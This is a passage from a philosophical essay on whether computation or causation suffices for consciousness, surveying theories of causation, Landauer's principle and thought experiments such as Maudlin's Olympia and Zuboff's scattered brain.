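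The debate has since turned to plasticity, the way a brain's connections change with use. In *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* (2025), O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger, one of whom co-wrote the original argument, maintain that a fixed feed-forward network cannot capture a network whose wiring depends on its history. They claim only that the unfolding argument doesn't prevent scientists from investigating whether loops or plasticity matter to consciousness, not that either is necessary for it. A defender of the original argument could reply that connection strengths are just more values to pass along the row, and a big enough row could do that for a run of fixed length with finitely many states. The caveat is more convincing when histories are long and resources are limited, as they are for real brains.

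### Living systems

Biologically minded critics want to restore more than wiring. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is the closest of them to functionalism, and Campero and colleagues call his position "fine-grained functionalism". On this view, what matters is still what the parts of a brain do, but a description of that must include activity inside and around cells, not just the firing of neurons. The reason to include these details is that they affect how a brain works, so a theory should leave out details that don't, just as functionalists leave out the weight of a brass wheel. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how brains work, and experiments could help to settle it.

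The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further and adds life to the list of physical features that a theory of mind should keep. In 2025, he argued that consciousness depends on our being living organisms, with brains that help keep a body alive. This view need not tie consciousness to carbon. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), which Seth co-wrote, distinguishes theories on which an organism's organization matters from theories that require a particular material. On an organizational version of Seth's view, the list needs nothing beyond life, because a material matters only if a living system needs it.

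But life has many features, including growth, reproduction, self-repair and the use of energy, and it isn't obvious which of them a mind would need. Reproduction seems unnecessary, since mules are usually sterile and nobody takes that as a reason to doubt that they feel pain.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, choose metabolism as the physics to keep, meaning the chemical activity by which an organism uses energy to maintain itself. Bishop had earlier defended a version of Putnam's argument about rocks. The new paper takes Lerchner's claim that computation depends on an observer's description and extends it to accounts that treat computation as a property of physical mechanisms. Bishop and Nasuto argue that the physical facts don't settle which physical differences count as different states, where the system ends, or how to interpret it, so somebody still has to decide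 these things.

They also argue that a mechanism's states don't matter to the mechanism itself. A counter is no better off in state 11 than in state 10, but a bacterium that has run out of sugar is in trouble however anyone describes it, because it will fall apart if its chemistry stops. In their view, adding a camera and motors to a computer doesn't change this, since the camera only supplies more signals for the program to process. They accept that an artificial system with the right physical dynamics could be conscious. The dynamics they require are only the processes by which a system keeps itself going, so it wouldn't have to be made of carbon.

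This restores the use of energy, which computational theories dropped, and gives a reason for doing so. But that reason may not be unique to metabolism. A candle flame also sustains itself, by melting the wax that feeds it, so Bishop and Nasuto need a further condition on how a system is organized. Identifying a metabolism also requires decisions about boundaries. Biologists can reasonably disagree about whether the bacteria in someone's gut are part of that person, and Bishop and Nasuto count a similar kind of choice against computation.

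### Does a restored property matter only through its effects?

A functionalist can make the same reply to all these biological proposals. If a property affects what a brain does, it belongs in the functional description, and anything else with the same effects could take its place. It's hard to see why experience should depend on a property that affects nothing.

Euan McLean's *Is the mind a program?* (2024), an essay on LessWrong, puts pressure on this reply by asking whether a brain has a functional description that leaves anything out. McLean's target is the claim that a computer on Earth could run a simulation of a brain, at normal speed, that has the same conscious experience as that brain. The simulation would need a description of the brain that meets three conditions:

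- it is simple enough for such a computer to run;
- it is causally closed, so that the present state and the inputs are enough to predict the next state without any lower-level details;
- it captures everything about the experience.

The two-bit counter is causally closed at the level of its bits, because we can predict what the circuit will do without knowing the exact voltages. If small differences in temperature often flipped a bit, the level of bits would no longer be closed, and an accurate description would have to include temperature.

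McLean doubts that evolution would produce such a clean level in brains. Engineers separate software from hardware so that many machines can run the same program, but a brain has to run only one mind. The separation also uses more energy. McLean says neuromorphic computers, whose hardware and software are more closely connected, are up to 10,000 times more energy-efficient than ordinary processors. Natural selection also tends to build on whatever is already there, much as a hurried programmer patches old code until every part depends on every other.

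The main empirical example is ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. McLean quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao on several ways it can influence neurons. ATP spreads waves of calcium that alter neural activity. Outside cells, it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing. Inside neurons, it is a source of another molecule that takes less than a second to change how they respond to signals. That molecule also helps regulate the calcium that neurotransmitter release depends on. A simulation that leaves ATP out may make wrong predictions, but one that includes it may also need the temperatures, electric fields and ion channels that affect how ATP spreads.

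Several commenters thought this proved too little. Charlie Steiner pointed out that no interesting system is perfectly closed, since a wiring fault can affect what a laptop does. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees, but argued that brains have less of it than people assume. Seth Herd, who has worked in computational neuroscience for 23 years, replied that other mechanisms mostly support and regulate the signals between neurons. If consciousness depended on every fine detail, Herd argued, people would lose it whenever they came near a magnet or their electrolytes were out of balance. Rafael Harth, who had more sympathy with the evolutionary argument, said that McLean needed to find a mechanism outside neural firing with a major computational role.

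Steven Byrnes made the most useful objection, which is that a brain can run an algorithm even if no simulation could predict its exact thoughts. If a building manager set a basement thermostat to 20.1°C instead of 20°C, the tiny change in the temperature of a tenant's brain could eventually lead to a completely different train of thought, but the tenant would still have the same memories, skills and goals. Likewise, *Super Mario 64* would be recognizably the same game on two chips that round numbers differently, even if a long enough sequence of button presses led to different results on each.

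Byrnes's examples show that a failure of closure matters only if the missing details play a systematic role. Suppose someone estimates the area of a pond on a map by throwing darts at random and counting how many land in the pond. A different series of throws would give a slightly different estimate by the same method, but the method wouldn't work without a way to tell whether a dart had landed in the pond. McLean's argument requires ATP to be more like the test for hits than the randomness of the throws. Cao's examples show that ATP has effects, but not that those effects are of this kind.

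Even if they are, the functionalist's reply still holds. In McLean's argument, ATP matters because it affects how neurons fire, which is a causal role. At most, the argument shows that the right program is too detailed for any computer on Earth to run. McLean didn't address whether a complete physical simulation would be conscious, leaving that for a later post.

The reply is weaker against Bishop and Nasuto. A simulated cell can process simulated sugar, but it doesn't stay in existence by doing so, because the computer's power supply keeps it running. A functionalist can say that this difference lies outside the cell's functional role, just as breaking down real food lies outside a stomach's causal topology. Bishop and Nasuto can answer that a system has a stake in its own states only if its own processing keeps it in existence. Describing the role in more detail won't settle this, because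 the two sides disagree about whether having a mind is a matter of filling a role at all.

### A better rule or another stopping point?

Chandaria and colleagues group theories of consciousness by which of five levels of description each treats as critical: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, or the organism together with its environment. They also built a statistical model to estimate how likely a system is to have the capacity for consciousness. For current language models, the estimates ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. The choice of critical level affected the estimates as much as the interpretation of the evidence did. They present these figures to illustrate how sensitive the estimates are to assumptions, not as a measured range.

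Seen this way, Godfrey-Smith and computational functionalists follow much the same rule. Both keep whatever makes a difference to how the system works, but they disagree about what that includes. Seth, and Bishop and Nasuto, instead keep whatever a system needs to be alive or to sustain itself. That rule would justify restoring energy while still leaving out colour or carbon. But it depends on a link between self-maintenance and experience, which a sceptic could reasonably question, much as critics question the functionalist's link between causal roles and experience.

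IIT has the most explicit rule, because it specifies in principle which parts, time steps and boundaries count and derives the causal requirement from a general claim about existence. Its rule also restores the least physics. Once we know how a system's units would respond to every intervention, their mass, energy and chemistry make no further difference in IIT. The theory therefore can't support the complaint that computational theories should have kept those properties along with causation. It also assumes that facts about what causes what remain when every other property of the units is removed.

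## Can causation be kept once matter and energy are dropped?

The complaint that computational theories keep causation arbitrarily assumes that causation is one physical property among others, like mass or charge. Whether it is depends on what causation is, and philosophers disagree about that. One event in the two-bit counter is enough to compare their theories. A NOT gate inverts the counter's right-hand bit to produce that bit's next value. When the counter moves from 00 to 01, the gate's input changes from 0 to 1 and its output from 1 to 0.

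An engineer can build this gate from a resistor and a transistor. The resistor connects the output wire to the power supply, so charge keeps flowing onto the wire. The transistor works like a valve between the wire and ground. A high voltage at the input opens the valve, the charge drains away, and the output goes low. A low voltage closes the valve, and the charge coming through the resistor makes the output high again.

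### Causation as the transfer of a physical quantity

The philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe tried to locate causation within physics by using conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose totals never change. In Dowe's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that possesses a conserved quantity. A causal interaction occurs where two such paths cross and the objects exchange some of that quantity. Salmon's version adds that the object must transmit the quantity, keeping a fixed amount of it between interactions.

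On either version, a rolling ball is a causal process and its shadow is not, because the shadow has a shape and a speed but no energy or momentum. Physics needs a distinction like this. A spot of light can sweep across a distant wall faster than light travels without violating relativity, since the speed limit applies only to causal processes. The theory also rules out the shadow of the clockwork counter, which reliably goes through the right states without computing anything.

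If Salmon and Dowe are right, nobody can keep causation while dropping energy, momentum and charge altogether. A functionalist can still say that it doesn't matter which quantity a system uses, since the circuit passes on charge and the clockwork passes on momentum. Accepting that a system needs some such quantity concedes little, because functionalists never thought a machine could run without anything physical, and Chalmers's requirement that each state reliably cause the next already called for a concrete system.

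But the theory fits computation badly. When the gate's input goes low, charge stops draining from the output, and the output rises on charge from the power supply, not from the input. Philosophers call this double prevention, because the low input prevents the transistor from preventing the rise. Dowe denies that double prevention is genuine causation and calls it "quasi-causation", a relation that depends on what would otherwise have happened. On his theory, then, the input causes the output to fall but only quasi-causes it to rise. People who design or describe computers have no use for that difference. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer objects more generally that, if quasi-causation serves the same purposes as causation in explanations and decisions, it has the better claim to the name.

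The bare definitions also don't settle which connections are relevant to an effect. The gate warms up as it switches, and some of the heat spreads along the output wire to the next gate. Heat is a form of energy, so the definitions don't explain why the voltage makes the next gate switch and the warmth does not. The philosopher James Woodward makes the same point with a chalk mark on a billiard ball, which travels with the ball but doesn't help to sink the next one. Dowe has added further conditions to deal with such cases. The definitions also leave open which of two connected events is the cause, and both philosophers use statistical patterns to decide.

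The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* adds that Salmon and Dowe's theory suits separate objects better than fields, because energy in an electromagnetic field doesn't follow a single identifiable path. Most modern transistors rely on an electric field across a layer of insulation. Causation as Salmon and Dowe define it therefore includes the physics that a functionalist wanted to leave out, but doesn't supply relevance or direction, which every computational description needs. In *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, Froeyman argues that their theory isn't even a new account of causation, because it reduces to an older physicalist theory by David Fair. He also argues that Salmon's earlier theory, which defines causal processes as those that can carry a mark, reduces to a theory about counterfactuals.

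### Causation as what would change

Interventionist theories start from the counterfactual idea that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents causes with equations that have a direction. For the gate, the equation is y = 1 − x, where x is the input and y is the output. The intervention do(x = 1) disconnects the input from whatever normally sets it, fixes its value at 1, and leaves every other equation unchanged.

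Intervening on something is different from observing it. Suppose someone inspects the counter at a random moment, so the right-hand bit, which is the gate's input, has a one-half chance of being 1. If they see that the gate's output is 0, the input must be 1. But if they force the output to 0 by briefly connecting its wire to ground, the chance that the input is 1 at that moment is still one half. Forcing the input would change the output, so causation runs from input to output.

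This account suits the functionalist well. The equation y = 1 − x describes a brass wheel as well as a transistor, and it applies equally to the rising output and the falling one. It gives causation a direction without referring to energy or measuring time.

Woodward specifies which ways of changing an input count as interventions. The intervention must be the only thing that sets the input. It must not affect the output by another route or share a cause with anything that does, and it must not change the output's other causes. An engineer who raised the input by overloading the power supply would learn little about the gate, because the overload might change the output directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out that all these conditions are about causes. Interventionism can therefore use some causal facts to explain others, but it can't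 define causation in non-causal terms. A functionalist who adopts it can describe causation without naming a material, but still has to take causation as given.

Deciding which interventions to allow is harder. Pearl's procedure replaces one equation with another, and a mathematician can do that to the abstract counter too. For example, if we replace its state after two steps, 10, with 11, the next state would be 00. If replacing equations were enough for causation, abstract objects would have causes and effects, and causation would no longer distinguish a running machine from its mathematical description.

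The encyclopedia contrasts this permissive "setting" notion with a stricter one, which requires that the intervention be possible, though not necessarily physically achievable. Any real process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides directly, but Woodward still accepts that the moon causes the tides, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. In the abstract counter, however, two steps from 00 lead to 10 by definition, so it is a contradiction to suppose that the same two steps lead to 11. We can consider another run that starts from 11, but that is a different sequence and not a change to the original.

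On the stricter notion, the abstract counter has no causes because nobody can coherently intervene on it. The printed table has none because changing one line leaves the others as they were. Interventionism thus offers functionalists a kind of causation that does not depend on materials and still excludes both the table and the abstract counter. But it relies on a notion of possibility that even its defenders find hard to make clear.

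### Causation as a pattern of events

Regularity theories, which go back to David Hume, reduce causation to regular succession. On this view, a NOT gate's output goes low whenever its input goes high, and nothing further ties the two events together. Greg Egan, who wrote *Permutation City*, similarly holds that causality is a matter of correlation.

Regularity theories make it difficult to exclude the printed table. Every line that ends in 0 has a line ending in 1 below it, and a million printed copies would show a regularity as dependable as the gate's. A regularity theorist can add that a cause must come before its effect. But then only time separates the circuit from the table, and the critic considers time a leftover from physics too.

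David Lewis's more elaborate version does better. Lewis pictured the world as a mosaic of local facts and took the laws of nature to be the regularities in the best overall summary of it. Laws about charge cover the gate as well as lightning and magnets, but no such law requires a line of ink ending in 0 to sit above one ending in 1. The difference between the gate and the table would then depend largely on the rest of the universe. An identical circuit with an identical history might contain no causes at all if the other events in its universe followed no such pattern. A functionalist who accepted this would have to say that whether a machine has a mind depends partly on distant events.

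Other philosophers think causation involves more than the mosaic. Tim Maudlin holds that the laws of physics produce later states from earlier ones. If so, causation is at least as physical as charge, and the critic is right to classify it as physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes dispositionalism, the view that to cause something is to dispose it to happen. A functionalist could accept this view more easily, since a brass wheel and a transistor can share a disposition to turn 1 into 0.

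### Russell's case against causes

In *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem* (1913), Bertrand Russell argued that advanced physics has no causes. He wrote that the motions of bodies under gravity involve no cause and no effect, but "merely a formula". The formula connects the state of the system at one time with its state at any other. We can use it to calculate the past from the future as well as the future from the past, so the future "determines" the past in exactly the sense that the past determines the future.

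Russell also attacked the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. Someone who puts a penny into a ticket machine usually gets a ticket, but an earthquake may upset the machine first. To guarantee the ticket, we have to count the absence of earthquakes, and eventually the whole environment, as part of the cause. A cause that large will almost certainly never happen again, so the principle becomes useless. A failing power supply or a stray cosmic ray could likewise stop the NOT gate from switching. Engineers shield and regulate circuits so that such disturbances rarely matter. Russell called a system like this "practically isolated" and thought that ordinary statements of the form "A causes B" describe the simplest systems of this kind.

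If Russell is right, fundamental physics doesn't contain causation in the way that it contains mass, so the charge of arbitrariness rests on a false premise. This is of limited help to functionalists, because they would be keeping something that physics lacks. But causation would be in the same position as computation. Both would describe shielded systems at a level where the exact voltage and the distant surroundings make no difference. A theorist who dropped the physical details and kept the causes would therefore not be keeping one part of fundamental physics while dropping another.

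Russell did not stay with his conclusion. By 1927 he was writing that all science rests on "induction and causality" (Frisch, 2020, *Notes to Causation in Physics*). *How Causal Realism Survived Russell's Attack* (Jovanović and Lazarević, 2025) reports that most philosophers of causation still hold that causation is real and independent of the mind. A review of Frisch's book *Causal Reasoning in Physics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that most philosophers of physics side with Russell about fundamental physics. Both majorities could be right if causation is real but not fundamental.

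Frisch argues that physicists need causal reasoning. In 2016, physicists announced that detectors in Washington and Louisiana had picked up matching gravitational waves from two colliding black holes. To infer the collision from physical laws alone, they would have needed exact data from a region many light years across. Instead, they reasoned that such similar signals must have a common cause. This inference works in only one direction of time, because we expect a common cause to precede what it explains.

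### Causal direction without flowing time

The physicist Julian Barbour believes time does not exist. He starts from the Wheeler-DeWitt equation, which describes the quantum state of the whole universe and has no time variable. In Barbour's picture, reality is a timeless collection of every possible arrangement of matter, which he calls Platonia, and quantum theory gives some arrangements more weight than others. Each arrangement is a complete "Now". One Now might include the counter in state 10 and a printout that reads 00, 01. In this picture, such records are all that remains of the past. Barbour thinks a single Now is enough for an experience.

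Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, accepts the timeless physics but finds it hard to believe that a brain frozen in one position experiences anything. He prefers to associate experience with causal links between arrangements, and he thinks the direction of those links can be inferred from statistics without reference to time.

We can illustrate his method with a faulty version of the counter, in which each new bit has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Suppose we have a long record of the counter's states but do not know which end came first. For one state in the record, let a be the left-hand bit and b the right-hand bit.

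If we know that the preceding state was 00, a has a 90 per cent chance of being 0. Learning b doesn't alter this, since the errors are independent. Now suppose we know only that the following state was 10. The chance that a was 0 is then 82 per cent. If we learn that b was 1, it rises to 90 per cent, and if we learn that b was 0, it falls to 10 per cent. The two bits have become informative about each other because both helped to produce a result that we know. In symbols,

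P(a | before) = P(a | before, b), but P(a | after) ≠ P(a | after, b).

Someone who didn't know which neighbour came first could try both and see on which side the dependence disappears, since that side contains the causes. This method recovers an order from the record without using duration or a moving present, which suggests that a theory could keep causation and drop most features of time.

The method doesn't work on the counter in good condition, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. When each state has exactly one predecessor and one successor, there are no errors to compare, and many proposed fundamental laws work this way. He turns to broader similarities instead. We would be astonished to find English-speaking humans on a planet so remote that no signal could have linked it to Earth or to any common source. Similar things usually share an ancestor in the direction we call the past, and this could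 mark the direction of causation even if the laws do not.

Many physicists and philosophers trace that asymmetry to the universe's orderly, low-entropy beginning. The direction of causation in a circuit might then be a fact about the early universe. Yudkowsky replies that we can compute a history step by step from an orderly beginning, whereas to get an orderly end we would have to simulate a vast number of histories and discard nearly all of them. One of his readers pointed out that we could instead compute a history with an orderly beginning and reverse the frames.

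Another reader doubted that nature generates neighbouring values independently, and the test can fail when it doesn't. Suppose the faulty counter's errors come from dips in the power supply that spoil both new bits at once. If the preceding state was 00 and b came out wrong, then a must be wrong too, so the bits are dependent given the state before them. But if the following state was 10, a was certainly 0 whatever b was, so the bits are independent given the state after them. The test therefore gives the wrong direction. Including the power supply in the record would correct this, but we would already need causal knowledge to know that we had included every shared cause.

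The method also doesn't distinguish a machine from a record of it. A printout of the faulty counter's states has the same statistics as the counter, so it passes the same test. For an ordinary printout, we can reply that the statistics reveal causes in the machine that made it, not in the ink, and an interventionist could prove this by altering a line and seeing that nothing else changes. That reply isn't available for Platonia as a whole. Yudkowsky relies on Pearl's work, but Pearl, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that in a model of the entire universe "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing remains outside to intervene. Some philosophers reject this because we can still imagine a different state of the universe and apply the laws to it. But this uses the permissive notion of intervention, by which the abstract counter also has causes.

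In *On the Nature of Time*, Wolfram explains time in terms of computation, rather than the reverse. He identifies the progress of time with the universe computing its own next state, one rewriting step after another. For many rules, the only way to learn what happens after a million steps is to go through them all, and this gives time its robustness. The two-bit counter is a poor clock by this standard, because anyone can find its state after a million steps by dividing by four and taking the remainder. Wolfram accepts that purely periodic systems have no robust progress of time.

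If Wolfram is right, time is not a leftover from physics, because time in physics comes from computation. But "carrying out" a step already sounds like something that happens in time. If the steps are only ordered, like the entries of a trace, they don't explain why anything progresses. He answers that the whole structure is timeless from outside, and that observers inside it have to discover it piece by piece because they can compute only a little at once. But discovering also sounds like something that happens in time, so his answer raises the same question.

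### What a computation costs in energy

Energy has a stronger claim to be part of computation than mass or colour, because one computational operation has a minimum price. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release heat. Suppose a memory cell may hold 0 or 1 and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held. Two possible states become one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T this means at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature,

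1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ordinary circuits use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. If a NOT gate's output wire has a capacitance of one femtofarad and charges to one volt, it loses 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules when it drains, about 170,000 times that minimum. None of this loss comes from the logic, because a NOT gate's input can always be worked out from its output, so no information is erased. An AND gate erases information because three of its four input pairs give 0. If all four pairs are equally likely and the machine discards the inputs, it loses about 1.2 bits on average.

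Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer never has to erase anything during a calculation. It can record every step, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to clear the record. The two-bit counter doesn't need the record. One reversible gate flips the left-hand bit if the right-hand bit is 1, and another then flips the right-hand bit. Together they carry out the counter's rule without losing information.

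The five-gate circuit and the two-gate circuit thus carry out the same rule, but only the five-gate one must dissipate energy, because it discards information. This requirement comes from how an engineer carries out the computation, not from the rule. Even where information is lost, the mathematics fixes only the number of bits. The number of joules depends on the temperature, and at 3 kelvin the same erasure could take a hundredth as much energy. So Landauer's principle gives no reason to include an amount of energy in the definition of a computation.

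Bennett's machines avoid wasting energy, but a physical computer still needs it to keep its states apart. The two states of a memory cell can have equal energy, but the energy barrier between them must be well above the energy of random thermal motion, or the bit would soon flip by itself. The machines also approach zero waste only as they run more and more slowly. A reversible machine driven by thermal jostling needs a slight push, which uses a little energy at each step, to run forwards more often than backwards. Without the push, the reversible counter would wander from 00 to 01, back to 00 and on to 11, following its rule forwards and then backwards.

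## Could a mind survive the loss of causal links between its states?

Several thought experiments keep a mind's states but remove some or all of the causal links between them. If experience would clearly stop without the links, that would be a reason for a theory of mind to require causation, however computation is defined. If experience would clearly continue, the requirement would be a mistake. The experiments differ widely in how much causation they remove, and people who agree that experience would survive the milder cases disagree about how much more could be removed.

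### Einstein's brain in a book

The mildest case removes almost no causal links. Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain* (1981) imagines an enormous book that records the state of Einstein's brain when he died. Each neuron has a page of numbers, including how much stimulation makes it fire, which other neurons it connects to, and how the numbers change after it fires. A patient reader could converse with the book by converting a question into firings of the hearing neurons, working through the pages and updating the numbers, and then turning the firings of the speech neurons back into words.

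While someone is consulting the book, its states cause one another. The numbers on one page lead the reader to alter the numbers on another, and different numbers would have led to different alterations. Every link passes through the reader, much as every step of a program passes through a computer's processor. A computational functionalist can therefore treat the book and its reader together as a very slow brain, and still deny that the book has experiences on a shelf, where it does nothing.

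The causal links between states disappear if the reader writes down every intermediate state and somebody else later leafs through the notes. Readers of *The conscious tape* disagreed about a similar case. One was comfortable calling a tape conscious if it held the complete history of a conscious machine's run. Another replied that a trace of a program isn't the program, but granted that a machine replaying the tape would reproduce the original consciousness. The replaying machine moves, so it involves causes of some kind, but the state it shows at one moment doesn't produce the state it shows at the next. Both come from the tape, as successive images on a cinema screen come from the film. If that kind of movement is enough for consciousness, it's hard to see why turning the pages of the notes wouldn't be.

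### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asked what happens when a replay has a real computer standing by. Suppose the two-bit counter has a reset button that sends it to 00, and nobody presses the button for an hour. For that hour, we could replace the counter with a music-box drum whose pins set the two bits to 00, 01, 10 and 11 over and over. The drum would produce the right states, but it would produce the same ones if someone pressed the button, so it isn't running the counter's program.

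Now we put four real counters beside the drum, each jammed in a different state. If someone presses the button, a lever stops the drum and frees the counter jammed in the current state, and that counter carries on from there. The assembly now follows all eight of the counter's rules. But as long as nobody presses the button, the four counters stay still and only the drum moves.

Maudlin's full-sized version starts with Klara, a clockwork Turing machine that might have to be as large as the solar system. Klara runs a program π on a tape τ, passing through the states S₀ to S_N. Maudlin supposes that, according to some computational theory, any machine that does this has a certain experience, such as a toothache. The tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. He then builds a second machine, Olympia, in four stages:

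1. He rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them. If Klara returns to a trough, he adds another trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same contents.
2. He builds an armature that travels along the row. At each trough it does what Klara would have done there, which is to knock open the drain, fill the trough from a hose, or leave it alone.
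3. He puts a float in each trough at the level the water should have when the armature arrives, and a latch holds it there until then.
4. He adds N + 2 copies of Klara, each jammed by a block of wood in the state that Klara would have reached at one step of the run. A chain connects each float to the matching block. If a trough has the wrong contents, its float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over while another chain stops the armature. The last copy takes over if the armature reaches the end.

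Maudlin counts Olympia as in state S if a freed copy of Klara is in S, or if the armature is passing the trough where Klara would have been in S. By this definition, Olympia does what π requires for any tape, so it runs π. But when the tape is τ, no float moves, the chains hang slack, and the gears in the copies of Klara neither move nor touch.

He uses Olympia to show that three claims, each of which a computationalist would want to accept, can't all be true:

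- Sufficiency: any machine that runs π on τ from S₀ to S_N has the toothache while it does so.
- Necessity: a system has the toothache only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
- Supervenience: if two systems go through exactly the same physical activity during a period, they have the same experience, if any, during that period.

Sufficiency implies that Olympia has a toothache. If someone disconnects the copies of Klara, only the armature is left, and it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. That is at most a trivial computation, so necessity implies that there is no toothache. But the physical activity is the same whether or not the copies are connected, so supervenience implies that there is a toothache in both cases or in neither.

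A computationalist might say that the activity differs because different things would have happened if the tape had been different. Maudlin replies that if someone removes a few pins from a pinball table that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though a harder push would now have another result. He also describes smaller changes to Olympia. Someone could hang a thin strip of metal between the motionless gears of each Klara, where it touches nothing but would jam the gears if they were freed. Or the chains could rust until they were too weak to pull out the blocks. According to the computational theory, the toothache ends when the strips go in, or when the rust passes a critical point, although nothing that moves has changed.

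Olympia's states are as artificial as those of Putnam's rock, which weakens the argument. The state "the armature is at the fifth trough, or some Klara is in S" groups together things with little in common. Olympia would probably fail Chalmers's suggested requirement that a single uniform mechanism lie behind each transition. But this requirement doesn't help with Maudlin's other example, in which researchers record every firing in someone's brain on two occasions. The recordings match perfectly, but between them the brain has lost a connection that carried no signal on either occasion. A computationalist can say that the damaged brain runs a very similar program, which supports the same experience. That answer is harder to give if the brain loses every connection that was idle.

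Maudlin allows that silicon or water pipes might be enough for a mind instead of neurons, provided that a pulse in one part still sets off a pulse in another. He thinks it is a mistake to abstract further and count two parts as connected merely because one would have responded if the other had been different. Under that test, the intact chain counts as a connection and the rusted one doesn't, even though nothing travels along either.

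Olympia is therefore a problem for definitions of implementation like Chalmers's, which depend on what a system would have done with other inputs. It's less of a problem for a functionalist who requires actual causal processes but places no requirements on idle parts. The argument gives that functionalist a reason to leave idle parts out, since experience seems to depend on what is happening at the time. But its supervenience premise already assumes that experience depends on physical activity, so the argument wouldn't persuade anyone who believes in timeless minds.

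### Does an unused response matter?

In *Conscious Computations* (1993), Hardcastle denies that the three claims conflict. She describes a hose machine that multiplies whole numbers, represented by the water levels in its tanks. If one of the two numbers is always 0, the machine only empties tanks, and the floats and spare tanks that would let it handle other numbers stay idle. By Maudlin's reasoning, the machine's multiplying would both depend on the idle parts and not depend on them, but nobody would infer that a program for multiplication is impossible.

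She solves this by separating a particular calculation from the program it belongs to. The calculation depends only on present activity, while running the program also depends on what the machine would do with other inputs. Similarly, she says, having a particular experience depends on present activity, while being a conscious system requires more. Olympia's armature would then have the toothache by itself, without being a conscious system. She also accepts that if the wind briefly blew some leaves in her garden into an arrangement that mimicked the state of her brain that morning, they would have the experience for that moment.

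This removes the contradiction only by giving up something close to Maudlin's necessity claim. It also means that causal links between states play no role in having an experience, since no earlier state of mind produced the arrangement of leaves. Hardcastle acknowledges that many programs can share the same inputs and outputs. Emptying a tank fits "multiply by zero" and "set everything to zero" equally well. If the inputs and outputs are enough for an experience regardless of the program, the internal organization that most functionalists care about is irrelevant to that experience.

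Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, replies that Olympia isn't computing, because in a computation the input has to be an active cause of what the machine does. The objection fits the armature, since a motor would drive it past the troughs even if they were all dry. Likewise, no bit on the reset counter's drum influences the next.

An engineer could rebuild Olympia to meet Barnes's condition, though. Suppose the armature stops at every trough. Where τ has a 1, the water's weight presses a lever that sends the armature on, and where τ has a 0, a spring lifts the empty trough, which has the same effect. Each entry on the tape now actively causes the next movement. If an entry is wrong, the armature stays put and a copy of Klara takes over. The copies still do nothing when the tape is τ, so Maudlin's question about them applies again, unless the rebuilt armature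 counts as computing without them.

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, offers an answer to Maudlin's difficulty, which he summarizes as the claim that consciousness depends on activity while computation depends on structure. On Klein's theory, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. A system can then implement a program running on some inputs even if it can't handle the rest. For example, a clockwork counter whose reset button has fallen off could still run the counter's program for as long as nobody needs to reset it. Spare counters next to it wouldn't affect the computation, so computation and experience would both depend on activity.

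This gives causation a more exact role than a list of conditionals does, because what counts is how the working parts actually bring about their changes. But a working part can also have dispositions it isn't using. The peg on the clockwork counter's right-hand wheel pushes the left-hand wheel at only two of the four steps. Suppose that at each of the other two steps, a thin obstacle slid into the peg's way and out again without touching it. The peg would briefly lose its disposition to push, but the wheels would turn exactly as before. Klein's theory has to treat that loss as irrelevant, because otherwise an obstacle that touches nothing could again make a difference to experience.

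Computationalists therefore face a dilemma. Requiring a system to be sensitive to inputs it never receives makes experience depend on parts that do nothing, but dropping the requirement makes it much harder to exclude Putnam's rock. The requirement is plausible for cognition but not for experience. We judge whether a pupil understands multiplication partly by how the pupil would have answered other questions, and a pupil who has only memorized that 7 × 8 is 56 doesn't understand why. A toothache at noon doesn't seem to depend in this way on what would have happened in other circumstances.

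The same distinction explains why Hardcastle's comparison with multiplication is not quite fair to Maudlin. Multiplying means following a rule that covers other numbers, so it is unsurprising that whether a machine is multiplying depends partly on idle parts. Maudlin considered limiting his conclusion to experience but was reluctant to do so. He pointed out that Olympia could solve a problem intelligently with the metal strips out of the way, and would solve the same problem stupidly, by the same movements, with the strips in place. That result seems right for the pupil, since the same answer can show understanding in one child and memory in another, but it seems much stranger for pain.

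### Zuboff's scattered neurons

In Olympia, the armature's position at one moment still helps to cause its position at the next. Zuboff, in *The Story of a Brain*, a short story from 1981, removes the links between the parts of a mind altogether. A group of scientists keep a dying man's brain alive in a bath and use a machine to give it pleasant experiences. They believe that the pattern of neural firing determines which experience someone has. They then change the arrangement step by step, and at several points a colleague called Cassander worries that they are removing something essential:

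1. A drunken watchman knocks the brain into two halves. The scientists plan to connect the halves with wires, so the parts of the brain no longer have to be next to each other.
2. Signals sent by wire or radio would arrive slightly late. The scientists instead fit each half with a cartridge that delivers, at the right moments, the impulses that the other half would have sent. The two halves no longer affect each other.
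3. They run one half on one day and the other half on another day, because neither half could register the difference.
4. A thousand years later, every neuron has its own bath, its own cartridge and its own attendant. The attendants still fire the neurons in the right order, though nobody remembers why order should matter when simultaneity didn't.
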